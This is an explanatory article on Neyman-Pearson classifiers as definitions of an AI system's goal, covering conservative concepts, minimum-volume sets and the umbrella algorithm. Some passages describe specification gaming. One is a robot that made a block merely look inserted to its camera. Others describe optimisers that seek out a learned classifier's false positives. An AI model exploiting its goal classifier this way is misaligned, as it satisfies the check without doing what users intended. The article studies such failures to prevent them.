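# Neyman-Pearson classifiers as definitions of goal fulfilment: what a false-positive bound guarantees when an optimiser searches for accepted outcomes

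## Goal classifiers, conservative concepts and the question between them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Most classifiers are designed to make few mistakes overall, but in many uses one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In cancer screening, for example, missing a cancer does more harm than ordering a needless second scan. In Neyman-Pearson classification, the user decides which mistake is worse and sets an upper limit on how often the classifier may make it. Within that limit, the method makes the other mistake as rare as it can. It is named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose 1933 lemma identifies the best rule when all the probabilities are known.

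Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their users intend, meet a similar imbalance when they use a classifier to tell a system what its goal is. People can recognise a good burrito or a tidy room far more easily than they can define one for a machine, so they collect examples of outcomes, label each one as fulfilling the goal or not, and train a classifier on the labels. The system then looks for actions whose outcomes the classifier accepts, which makes the classifier, including its mistakes, the definition of the goal. If the classifier rejects a good burrito, the system makes another one, but if it accepts a poisoned burrito, somebody may eat it. A method that limits false acceptances therefore looks suitable.

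### Counting the mistakes

An outcome is a success (class 1) if it fulfils the goal as the user meant it, and a failure (class 0) otherwise. A trained model gives each outcome a score, and the classifier accepts outcomes that score above a threshold. The classifier can make two kinds of error: accepting a failure, called a false acceptance (in statistics, a false positive or type I error), and rejecting a success, called a miss (a false negative or type II error). Raising the threshold makes false acceptances rarer and misses more common.

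Suppose a team tries a classifier on 1,000 failures and 200 successes, and it accepts 10 of the failures and 150 of the successes. Its false-acceptance rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Its miss rate is 50 in 200, or 25%. Of the 160 outcomes it accepts, 10 are failures, or about 6%. A Neyman-Pearson classifier limits only the false-acceptance rate, and the limit is usually written α (alpha).

Nobody can observe the true false-acceptance rate, so the builder estimates it from labelled failures. Because a model tends to do better on examples it was trained on, the builder must keep some failures out of training and use this calibration set only to place the threshold. An unlucky calibration set can still put the threshold too low, so the guarantee includes a second number, δ (delta), which is the allowed probability that the finished classifier's true false-acceptance rate exceeds α. If α is 1% and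 δ is 5%, a builder who repeated the whole procedure many times on fresh data would exceed the 1% limit at most about one time in twenty.

The false-positive guarantee assumes that every failure, in the calibration set and later in use, is drawn independently from the same distribution. An inspector who tests 500 bolts from random places in a crate learns something about the rest of that crate, but not about bolts from another factory or a bolt that someone picked out because it would pass.

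A system pursuing a goal picks outcomes in the same way. A reader describes a case from robotics in a comment on *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page on Arbital, which hosts explanatory articles about mathematics and AI. Researchers demonstrated a task, which the commenter remembers as putting a block into a slot. They trained a robot to recognise success, then trained it to do something it would recognise as success. The robot moved the block to a spot where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, though it was far away. The commenter thinks the team solved the problem by adding data on the position of the robot's joints. The story is second-hand and the problem was easy, but the hard problem has the same parts, since there too a system searches for outcomes that a learned classifier accepts and can find a false positive.

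### Simple, but not too simple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one possible defence in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. A conservative concept is a rule that covers the known successes, is reasonably simple, and accepts as little else as possible. In his example, a user has a category of numbers in mind and says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no to 4, 14 and 28. Many rules fit those answers.

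| Rule | Numbers it accepts | Yudkowsky's description |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | Simple |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Simple and conservative |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | Slightly more complicated, more conservative |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | Conservative but not simple |

A learner that prefers the simplest rule settles on "all odd numbers" and accepts −1 and 9^999, which are odd but otherwise have little in common with 3 and 19. Yudkowsky sees the same error in a very early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. A simple concept of a smile might also cover tiny molecular smiley faces, and a powerful system could make vastly more of those than of real smiles. A conservative concept might admit only smiles on human heads. He considers that closer to the intended goal, but doesn't call it a solution to alignment.

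In Yudkowsky's burrito problem, an AI must make a burrito that really is one and is safe to eat. If the system is shown five burritos and five other things, none of which contains botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poison. The user could add a burrito laced with botulinum and label it a failure, but the system might still not learn to avoid ricin, and after an example with ricin it might not learn to avoid radioactive iodine-131. Somebody would have to think of every poison in advance. Yudkowsky hopes that a conservative concept can avoid some of this work by relying on the positive examples, which happen to contain no poison. The rule must still be broad enough to allow a sixth burrito that differs, molecule by molecule, from the first five.

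The concept also has to apply to the right kind of thing. A narrow concept of burrito pictures would be of little use, because two burritos can look identical in a photograph when only one is poisonous. Yudkowsky wants the concept to apply to the causes of the sensory data, meaning the system's model of the actual burritos, whereas the concept used by the robot with the block applied only to camera images.

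A commenter on the Arbital page about open subproblems doubts that a good enough probabilistic classifier would make a narrow concept unnecessary by letting the system produce whatever is most likely to be a burrito. Suppose the user has labelled fresh burritos as successes and stale ones as failures. A system that maximises the learned probability might remove every trace of staleness and then keep going, making the burrito fresher than any real one. A system using a narrow concept would stop near the examples. The commenter allows that a learner might fix this without help if it considered enough hypotheses, including one on which a burrito can be too fresh. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was more confident of that. In *It seems critical to distin...* (2016), he argued that a learner could find the concept "definitely a burrito" by itself, given a good enough judge.

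### Ten thousand screwdrivers

MIRI's *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gave a more formal version, listing conservative concepts among eight open research problems. Its example is a system that has to make screwdrivers after seeing detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The user wants a fairly average screwdriver, but an extremely tiny one may be cheaper and easier to make, and a rule that captures only the general shape would accept it.

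They explain the tiny screwdriver by quoting a point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, optimising it often pushes the others to extreme values. Size is one of those other variables if the learned rule ignores it. The concept therefore must not be as simple as possible, because the system can set any property that a simple rule leaves out to whatever value is easiest to achieve.

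The goal concept also mustn't be as small as possible, because it has to accept something new for the system to have anything to achieve. The smallest rule that covers the examples accepts only those 10,000 screwdrivers. The system can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it would have to report that it cannot make a screwdriver.

The naive approach, as Taylor and colleagues call it, is to train a classifier and have the system make the object that the classifier accepts with the highest confidence. Their main objection concerns the negative examples, which have to represent the failures that the classifier will meet later. Once a system searches for high-scoring objects, the failures that matter are strange edge cases, and a training set seldom has many of those. They cite *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which studies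 small, deliberately chosen changes to an input that lead a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. Adding such inputs to the training data with correct labels helps only in part, because people may struggle to label very odd objects and the retrained models of the time still had further adversarial examples.

Many rules lie between the simplest and the smallest, and nobody has said exactly which of them is the conservative concept. Yudkowsky's examples fit both a set of nine odd numbers and a set of seven primes. The problem is worse for burritos, because "as few things as possible" requires a way of counting possible things, and neither text gives one. Taylor and colleagues write that it is unclear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether such concepts are a natural kind, meaning a category with some real unity behind it. Conservative concepts may be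 a loose family of rules that happen to match people's intuitions about caution. If so, a precise substitute from statistics would be useful even if it matched those intuitions imperfectly.

### The question in the comments

A commenter on Yudkowsky's page soon asked whether it would be fair to summarise the idea as a classifier that avoids false positives while remaining simple.

The reply agreed about the purpose but objected to the summary, because every classifier should avoid false positives in some sense and the description means little until someone says how. A more serious problem was that the training data "may be ambiguous in some way we don't know about". In that case the system lacks the information to work out what the user meant by finding the simplest rule that fits, so it has to stay very close to the positive examples.

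According to a further comment, there is presumably a trade-off between false positives and false negatives, and a conservative classifier accepts many more false negatives to keep false positives rare. If generic techniques for doing this already exist, would they not find a conservative concept boundary by default? Neyman-Pearson classification is such a technique.

Another commenter on the Arbital page wrote the proposal as a loss, a quantity for the learner to make as small as possible:

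loss = 100 × (1 − λ) × (false-acceptance rate) + (1 − λ) × (miss rate) + λ × (complexity penalty)

Here λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much simplicity counts. Suppose first that λ is zero, so simplicity doesn't count. A rule that accepts 1% of failures and misses 20% of successes has a loss of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. A stricter rule that accepts 0.1% of failures and misses 60% of successes has a lower loss, 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Rejecting everything gives a loss of exactly 1, so no rule with a false-acceptance rate above 1% can have the lowest loss. The weight of 100 therefore implicitly caps that rate at 1%. Restoring the complexity penalty doesn't loosen the cap, as long as "reject everything" counts as the simplest rule. A Neyman-Pearson classifier makes the cap explicit and lets the user choose it.

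The same commenter thought that conservative concepts differ from this, if at all, only in detecting ambiguity, as in "knows what it knows" learning, where a learner withholds an answer when its plausible hypotheses disagree.

Yudkowsky's own numbers suggest that there is a difference. The three negative examples, 4, 14 and 28, are all even. The rule "all odd numbers" accepts none of them and accepts all four positive examples, so both of its error rates are zero. Penalising false acceptances 100 or a million times as heavily therefore doesn't change its loss. Only the complexity penalty decides between the rules, and it favours "all odd numbers". A heavy penalty on false acceptances narrows the boundary only where somebody has supplied a failure to exclude. A defender of the loss can answer that the user should collect a wider range of failures, including −1 and 9^999. That would work here,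 but the user would again have to list what to exclude, as with the list of poisons.

One part of the commenter's question is whether the accepted region is narrow. A false-acceptance rate weights each kind of failure by how often it occurs in the source of the data, whereas a conservative concept is supposed to exclude unfamiliar things however rare they are. The accepted region could therefore include a huge variety of bizarre burritos that add almost nothing to the rate because they are rare in that source.

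The other part is whether the error bound holds for inputs that an optimiser chooses. An optimiser here is any process that generates or selects inputs because the classifier accepts them or scores them highly. A narrow region doesn't guarantee that the bound holds. Yudkowsky concedes that even a simple and conservative concept might contain some dangerous instances, and that enough optimisation pressure could find them. Correct calibration doesn't guarantee it either. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about a neural network that appeared to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, until researchers noticed that the Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days. They add that the Soviets learn of the network and start to disguise their tanks as American. The new pictures no longer come from the same source as the old ones, so the statistical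 guarantees no longer hold. A system that searches for acceptable burritos also changes which inputs reach the classifier, even though it has no hostile motive.

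## How the Neyman-Pearson rule draws its boundary

Many classifiers could meet the same limit on false acceptances, some accepting a narrow range of outcomes and others a very wide one. The Neyman-Pearson method picks the one with the fewest misses. To find it, suppose the builder knows exactly how common every outcome is among failures and among successes. Nobody knows this in practice, but the ideal case shows what a perfect classifier of this kind would accept.

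Let p0(x) be the probability of outcome x among failures and p1(x) its probability among successes. (For a continuous quantity such as length, these are probability densities.) The builder chooses a region A of outcomes to accept, so as to

minimise the miss rate, P1(x outside A), subject to a false-acceptance rate, P0(x inside A), of at most α.

Every outcome in the acceptance region uses up part of the false-positive bound α and adds some successes, so the rule first accepts the outcomes with the most successes per failure. Suppose an inspector sorts burritos into four grades.

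| Grade | Share of all failures | Share of all successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| B | 4% | 40% | 10 |
| C | 15% | 20% | 1.3 |
| D | 80% | 10% | 0.13 |

With α at 5%, the classifier can accept grades A and B, which contain 70% of the successes. With α at 3%, accepting all of grade A leaves 2 percentage points, enough to accept half of grade B. If the classifier accepts each grade B burrito with probability 1/2, it accepts 30% + 20% = 50% of the successes on average. Rigollet and Tong (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, include this kind of random choice in their statement of the lemma, for outcomes exactly on the threshold.

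The last column of the table is the likelihood ratio, p1(x)/p0(x). The Neyman-Pearson lemma says that the best region consists of the outcomes whose ratio exceeds some number k, where k makes the false-acceptance rate exactly α. Call this region A*. The proof compares it with any rival region B whose false-acceptance rate is at most α. Outcomes that belong to both regions cancel out. Every outcome in A* but not in B has p1 greater than k × p0, and every outcome in B but not in A* has p1 no greater than k × p0. Adding these up gives

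P1(A*) − P1(B) ≥ k × [P0(A*) − P0(B)] ≥ 0.

The bracket can't be negative, because P0(A*) equals α and P0(B) is at most α. The rival therefore accepts no more successes than A* does.

The rule depends only on the ratio of an outcome's frequency among successes to its frequency among failures. It ignores how rare the outcome is overall and how closely it resembles a known success. An outcome that never occurs in either class has no ratio, and the lemma permits either answer. Ignoring rarity and resemblance was no drawback in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), which dealt with choosing between two hypotheses about where some data came from. According to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021), people began to use the idea for classification only in the 21st century.

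### Limits and prices

*Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2018) illustrates the rule with a single measurement x. In both classes x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but its mean is 0 among failures and 2 among successes. The two classes are equally common. The classifier with the lowest overall error rate accepts everything above 1 and gets 16% of each class wrong. With the false-positive bound α set at 5%, the Neyman-Pearson rule accepts everything above 1.645 and rejects 36% of the successes.

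Another way to treat the errors unequally is cost-sensitive learning, in which the user puts a price on each kind of mistake and the classifier minimises the expected bill. With known distributions this also leads to a threshold on the likelihood ratio:

k = (cost of a false acceptance × share of failures) ÷ (cost of a miss × share of successes).

The cut-off at 1.645 corresponds to k = 3.6, so when the classes are equally common, it is the right choice for a user who considers a false acceptance 3.6 times as bad as a miss. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this connection to solve Neyman-Pearson problems with cost-sensitive methods.

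The cost-sensitive approach requires the user to put a number on the harm of each kind of error, while the Neyman-Pearson approach requires an acceptable error rate. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) points out that some harms, such as a patient's anxiety and pain, are hard to express as numbers, while a doctor may well be able to name an acceptable error rate. A change in the mix of cases also moves the cost-sensitive cut-off but not the Neyman-Pearson one. If nine cases in ten become failures and the weights on the two errors stay the same, the cost-sensitive cut-off rises to 2.74, where it accepts 0.3% of failures and misses 77% of successes.

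That stability can be a disadvantage. With nine failures for every success, the cut-off at 1.645 still accepts 5% of failures, but they make up 41% of everything it accepts, compared with 7% when the classes were equally common. A user who cares about the share of bad burritos among those served would want the cut-off to move.

A heavy weight on false acceptances can also be much stricter than the limit it implies. The commenter's loss on the Arbital page gave false acceptances a weight of 100, which implied a limit of 1%. In this example, without the complexity penalty, that weight puts the cut-off at 3.30, so the classifier accepts just 0.05% of failures and misses 90% of successes. A Neyman-Pearson rule with α at 1% would put the cut-off at 2.33 and miss 63% of successes.

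### Narrow failures and wide failures

A classifier that accepts everything above 1.645 also accepts x = 10. This is eight standard deviations above the typical success, and fewer than one success in a thousand trillion would be that extreme. But a failure at 10 is rarer still. The likelihood ratio in this example is e^(2x − 2), which at x = 10 is e^18, or about 66 million. An outcome at 10 that came from one of these two distributions would therefore almost certainly be a success.

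An optimiser that maximises the ratio won't stop at 10. The ratio grows without limit as x increases, so the optimiser keeps moving further from anything the user has labelled.

If the failures have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1 and everything else stays the same, the ratio becomes 3e^(−4x²/9 + 2x − 2), which peaks at x = 2.25 and falls on both sides.

| With α at 5% | Failures with standard deviation 1 | Failures with standard deviation 3 |
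|---|---|---|
| Accepted region | Everything above 1.645 | About 2.0 to 2.5 |
| Successes missed | 36% | 81% |
| Highest likelihood ratio | No maximum | 3.85, at x = 2.25 |
| Likelihood ratio at x = 10 | 66 million | About 1 in 100 billion |

When failures are widely spread, an outcome at 10 is much more likely to be a failure than a success, so the classifier rejects it. An optimiser that maximises the likelihood ratio settles at 2.25, close to the typical success. However, the classifier also rejects many successes, because failures are spread across the region where successes are common.

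Changing α has much less effect on the shape of the region. With narrow failures and an α of one in a million, the cut-off rises only to 4.75. The classifier then rejects 99.7% of successes but still accepts x = 10. With wide failures, even an α of 20% gives a region that runs only from about 1.2 to 3.3 and misses 33% of successes. For two normal distributions on a line, the accepted region is finite whenever the failures have the larger standard deviation, whatever the value of α.

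A team that collects its bad burritos from ordinary kitchen mistakes may therefore get a very wide region, even with a tiny α. To get a narrow one, it needs to include failures that lie well beyond the successes in every direction that matters.

### Failures everywhere

In the extreme case, the failures could be spread evenly over the whole input space. Then p0 is constant, so the likelihood ratio depends only on p1. The Neyman-Pearson rule accepts the regions where successes are most concentrated, and its false-acceptance rate is the fraction of the input space that it accepts.

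Statisticians call such a region a minimum-volume set. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) defines it as the smallest set that holds at least a given share of a distribution. Under mild conditions, minimising the volume for a given share of successes has the same solutions as maximising the share for a given volume. If a region contains as many successes as possible for its volume, no smaller region contains as many.

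It matters, though, whether the user fixes α or the share of successes accepted. Suppose the successes have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, as before, and the failures are spread evenly between −10 and 10. An α of 5% then gives an interval of length 1, from 1.5 to 2.5, which misses 62% of successes. If somebody decides that values from −100 to 100 are possible, the same α gives an interval of length 10, from −3 to 7, and the classifier accepts practically every success and much else. If the user instead fixes the share at 95%, the smallest interval is 0.04 to 3.96 in both cases. Scott and Nowak prefer to fix the share for a similar reason.

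This is close to a conservative concept, and volume provides the missing measure of how much a rule accepts. The set can also include a sixth burrito, because it covers the areas between and around the first five if successes are common there. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* starts from a similar idea. It considers a system that makes burritos atom by atom, and it uses no negative examples because edge cases lie outside the area that the training data covers.

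Scott and Nowak's work also makes the demand for simplicity more precise. When the builder has only a sample, the smallest set that covers it consists of the sample points themselves, which is the rule that accepts only 3, 5, 13 and 19. They avoid this by choosing from a limited collection of sets and allowing a margin of error that grows with a set's complexity. In one version, a set that takes L bits to describe has the margin

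√[(L × ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2n],

where n is the number of successes in the sample and δ is the allowed probability of being wrong. Take δ at 5% and the 10,000 screwdrivers from MIRI's example. If a 100-bit rule covers every screwdriver in the sample, it also covers at least 94% of such screwdrivers in general. A 1,000-bit rule can only promise 81%. With five burritos, even a 10-bit rule has a margin of more than 100 percentage points, so the sample promises nothing.

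Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, object to the assumption that the failures are uniform. In novelty detection, a program sees only normal examples and has to recognise anything abnormal. The usual method accepts the areas where normal examples are dense. Blanchard and his colleagues show that this rule is best if abnormal cases are spread evenly over those areas, but can otherwise do arbitrarily badly.

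Poison that leaves a burrito looking average is one example. Suppose the failures cluster tightly around the typical success, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. The smallest interval that holds 95% of successes accepts practically all of these failures. A Neyman-Pearson rule built for this failure distribution, with α at 5%, rejects values from 1.80 to 2.20, which excludes only 16% of successes. But it accepts every value outside that range, however extreme.

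Blanchard and colleagues propose learning from an additional, unlabelled sample that mixes normal and abnormal cases. If a fraction π of the mixture is abnormal, the density of the mixture divided by the density of normal cases equals (1 − π) + π × (abnormal density ÷ normal density). This value increases with the ratio used in the lemma, so the builder can find the right boundary without labelled failures, provided the unlabelled sample contains the failures that matter.

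Another option is to mix real failures with artificial ones. If we replace 1% of the earlier narrow failures, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with random points between −20 and 20, the best region at α = 5% changes from everything above 1.645 to the interval from 1.65 to 5.48. The classifier still misses only 36% of successes. So a small number of random failures can give the region an upper limit with almost no increase in missed successes, at least for a single measurement with known distributions.

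### What counts as volume

The boundary depends on the scale used to measure the space. Suppose that the typical good screwdriver is 20 cm long and that the logarithm of length follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a logarithmic scale, the smallest interval that holds 95% of good screwdrivers runs from 7.5 to 53 cm. On a linear scale, it runs from 5.2 to 46 cm. A 6 cm screwdriver is therefore acceptable on the linear scale but not on the logarithmic one, even though the data are the same.

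Stretching part of the space lowers the density there, and squeezing it raises the density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under weak conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can make the density the same everywhere, so that no outcome looks more normal than another, or can give the outcomes almost any ranking. They also prove that a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. These problems remain even when the true density is known perfectly.

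Likelihood ratios don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies p0 and p1 by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels. A Neyman-Pearson rule for a fixed distribution of failures therefore gives the same verdicts in any coordinates. The arbitrary choice of coordinates matters only when we assume that failures are uniform, because failures that are uniform in centimetres aren't uniform in logarithms of centimetres.

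For a goal concept, the choice of coordinates determines which differences count as large. Arbital recommends conservatism about the causes of the sensory data, which would mean measuring volume in the system's model of burritos rather than in pixels. That seems right, but a model can also represent the same burritos in many different coordinate systems. Le Lan and Dinh find that this dependence on coordinates can persist even when a learned representation contains only the relevant information.

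High dimensionality is a further problem. In a 1,000-dimensional cube, a smaller cube that spans 99.7% of every side takes up only 5% of the volume. If failures are uniformly distributed over the large cube, a classifier with α at 5% could accept nearly the full range of every variable. To make the region narrow, the user would have to set an extremely small α or fix the share of successes instead.

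The centre of the region can also be unlike a typical success. When successes follow a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, nearly all of them lie between 29 and 34 units from the centre. The minimum-volume set still includes the centre because the density is highest there, and an optimiser that maximises the density would choose it.

Finding the set is also hard. Scott and Nowak's error bound for one family of sets shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of relevant dimensions, so with ten of them the builder needs about a thousand times as much data to halve the bound. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, call the fully general problem statistically intractable. Even when the set only has to compete with the best ball, finding the smallest ball that holds a given share of the points is NP-hard,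 meaning that no efficient method is likely to exist. (This "NP" has nothing to do with Neyman and Pearson.)

Their own method finds an ellipsoid whose average radius is almost as small as the best ball's. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, it would be about 1% too large, which multiplies the volume by about 10^43.

### A penalty on accepted volume

The alignment researcher Alex Turner proposes in *Open-Category Classification* to build the preference for small regions into training. He wants a classifier that leaves most of the input space as "unknown", and he adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

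loss = classification error + λ × complexity + penalty on the share of the input space that known classes occupy.

The volume term pulls the boundary in towards the examples, while the complexity term keeps it from shrinking to a contorted shape around each one. The classifier may leave out a few unusual training examples if including them would require a large expansion. If more examples of the same kind arrive, the errors add up until they outweigh the penalty for moving the boundary outwards. The result is roughly a minimum-volume set, except that the user chooses how heavily to penalise volume instead of fixing the share of successes.

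The penalties have to be added. A discussion under the post considers multiplying the error by the volume, but a classifier could then make the product zero by labelling everything unknown.

The main difficulty is measuring the volume. Nobody can check every possible image, and random images are nearly all noise, so sampling them shows little except whether a class extends indefinitely in some direction. The calculation is easy for a decision tree. If a tree's only input is one grey pixel with 256 possible values and it accepts 192 and above, it accepts 64 values, or 25%. Neural networks don't divide the space so neatly, and Turner notes that a tree extracted from a network may not match the network closely enough.

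He prefers to compress the images first, using an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce each image to a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from them. The program then searches this smaller space along a grid for the outer surface of the accepted region. He argues that the interior hardly matters, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

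He worried in an earlier version of the proposal, *Ambiguity Detection*, that the compressed space might not represent unseen data properly. He later decided that it only has to preserve the relative volumes. Le Lan and Dinh's result is a reason to keep worrying, because an autoencoder can stretch or squeeze any part of the space. Turner suggested a test on inputs small enough to count one by one, but reported no experiment.

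Scott and Nowak also suggest a more established way to get a similar effect. The builder generates random points, labels them as failures and trains an ordinary Neyman-Pearson classifier to tell them from the successes. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006) tried this with support vector machines, a type of classifier popular at the time, and found it more reliable than a version that learned from the successes alone. With large images, it has the same problem as Turner's proposal, because random points almost never fall near a real picture.

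### Sets that can be empty

*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) avoids measuring volume. Most classifiers estimate how probable each label is for a given image, and those probabilities must add up to one even if the image resembles nothing in the training data. In the paper's example with measurements of three iris species, one standard classifier assigned almost the whole space to a single species.

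The method estimates the density of images within each class, rather than the probability of each class given an image. For each class, it learns a density from some of the examples, applies it to the rest, and sets a threshold that a share 1 − α of those held-out examples pass. A new image receives every label whose threshold it passes. An ambiguous image may get several labels, and an unfamiliar one may get none, which means "I don't know". For a class called "success", the accepted region is an estimate of a minimum-volume set.

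Here α limits misses, not false acceptances. The method guarantees that the set of labels contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α, but it does not limit how many wrong labels the set also contains.

They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 2,048 features from an existing neural network. With α at 1%, a very permissive setting, the method gave no label to any of 100 images of random noise. It also gave none to eleven paintings by Jackson Pollock, whereas a standard network was more than 50% confident that seven of them showed things like an ant, a coil or a spider web. The result for the paintings is less impressive because it used an α of 50%, which also makes the method reject about half of the genuine images in each class. On ordinary photographs, a setting with 50% accuracy left a quarter of the images without a label and gave an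 average of 2.7 labels per image.

The method learns each class separately, so it doesn't use information from the other classes to place the boundary. Hechtlinger and colleagues describe a variant that subtracts a multiple of the other classes' densities. With two classes, it accepts x when p1(x) − λ × p0(x) exceeds a threshold. The lemma gives the same rule for a mixture of real and uniform failures. On the iris data, the variant produced boundaries much like a standard classifier's but still left unfamiliar flowers unlabelled.

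Hechtlinger and colleagues also tested images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. Some attacks make the smallest change that causes any mistake. The label induced by these attacks appeared in the set for about 38% of the images with α at 50%, and for about 70% with α at 25%. They stress that the true label usually appeared about as often or more often, so the user would at least see that the image was ambiguous. A goal classifier that only decides whether an outcome counts as a success would have accepted those images. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label changed the images more, and that label appeared in the set in at most 10% of cases with α at 50% and 26% with α at 25%. However, the attacks were designed to fool an ordinary classifier, and none of them searched for images that would pass the density threshold.

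## The umbrella algorithm step by step

Without the true distributions, a builder has only a model that scores outcomes and a limited number of labelled failures. The obvious method, raising the threshold until no more than 5% of those failures pass, kept the true false-acceptance rate below 5% only about half the time in a simulation by Tong and colleagues. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 outcomes each from the two bell curves in their earlier example and set a threshold on every one.

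The error rate measured in a sample is too low about as often as it is too high, so aiming exactly at the limit leaves no margin for sampling error. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several held-back parts of the data, did no better. It can correct for testing a model on the examples used to train it, but even an unbiased estimate is too low about half the time. A related simulation used a separate test set to choose the threshold, and about 30% of the classifiers still exceeded the limit.

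The problem is worse if a flexible model has already seen the failures. Tong and colleagues also used gene measurements from 498 samples of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, where the error to avoid was labelling a high-risk case as lower risk. They set the limit at 10% and chose the threshold on the training data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then misclassified 53% of the high-risk test cases. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with neural networks that screen molecules for harmful effects. Without a separate calibration step, the networks could exceed the chosen limit in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments.

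### Choosing a rank

The umbrella algorithm, which Tong and colleagues published in 2018, adds the missing margin. It works with any model that produces a score.

1. Split the labelled failures at random into two halves.
2. Train the model on one half, together with all the successes.
3. Score the other half, which is the calibration set, and rank its n scores from lowest to highest.
4. For each rank k, calculate v(k), an upper limit on the probability that a threshold at the kth score lets through more than a share α of all failures.
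5. Find the lowest rank for which v(k) is at most δ, and accept only outcomes that score above the calibration score at that rank.

The formula for step 4 is

v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Step 5 takes the lowest permitted rank because a higher threshold would reject more successes.

The proof needs only the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin flips. Let q be the unknown score that exactly a share α of all failures exceed. A threshold is too low exactly when it lies below q. The kth-ranked calibration score lies below q if at least k of the n calibration scores do. Each score independently has a probability of 1 − α of lying below q, so the number below q follows a binomial distribution, and v(k) is the probability that this number is at least k. If many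 outcomes share the same score, there may be no score that exactly a share α of failures exceed. The probability for each calibration score is then at most 1 − α, and v(k) is still an upper limit on the probability that the threshold is too low.

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model. Here are the highest ranks for 100 calibration failures and an α of 5%.

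| Rank of the threshold | Calibration failures above it | Average true false-acceptance rate | Probability that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| 96th | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| 97th | 3 | 4.0% | 26% |
| 98th | 2 | 3.0% | 12% |
| 99th | 1 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| 100th | 0 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

With δ at 5%, the umbrella algorithm chooses the 99th score. The obvious method would choose the 95th, because exactly 5% of the calibration failures lie above it.

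Tong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data with six kinds of model and about 250 calibration failures. For that number, the formula selects the 244th score and predicts an average false-acceptance rate of 2.8%, with a 3.1% probability of exceeding the limit. In the simulations, the average rate was 2.8% for every model, and between 2.0% and 3.6% of the classifiers exceeded the limit.

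They also repeated the random split up to 15 times and combined the resulting classifiers by voting. With 15 splits, at most 0.5% of the combined classifiers exceeded the limit. The average number of misses barely changed, but the number varied less between data sets. The proof covers only a single split, so the evidence for voting comes from these simulations.

### How many failures it takes

The strictest threshold available is the highest calibration score, for which v(n) = (1 − α)^n. If even this is greater than δ, the algorithm can't produce a classifier. The calibration set must therefore contain at least

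n = log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

failures, rounded up.

| α | δ | Calibration failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 29 |
| 5% | 10% | 45 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 5% | One in a million | 270 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 5% | About 3 million |

(Tong and colleagues print the 29 and the 45 the other way round.)

The builder needs few extra failures to make δ very small, but an enormous number to make α very small. When δ is 5%, the number needed is roughly 3/α. For an α of one in a million, a team labelling 1,000 failures a day would need more than eight years to fill the calibration set, and the classifier would have to reject every failure in it.

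A calibration set of the minimum size also leads to many misses. In the example with two bell curves, the ideal rule for an α of 5% misses 36% of successes. With 59 calibration failures, the threshold is their highest score and the average false-acceptance rate is 1.7%. At that rate, the classifier misses 55% of successes. With 1,000 calibration failures, the threshold is the 962nd-lowest score, the average false-acceptance rate rises to 3.9%, and the share of successes missed falls to about 41%.

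Sometimes nobody can collect more examples of failure. Tong and colleagues used 6,365 historical cases from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities around the world. Each case had 32 variables, such as infant mortality, type of government and recent coup attempts. A state-led mass killing began the following year in only 60 cases. These are class 0 because missing a coming mass killing is worse than raising a false alarm.

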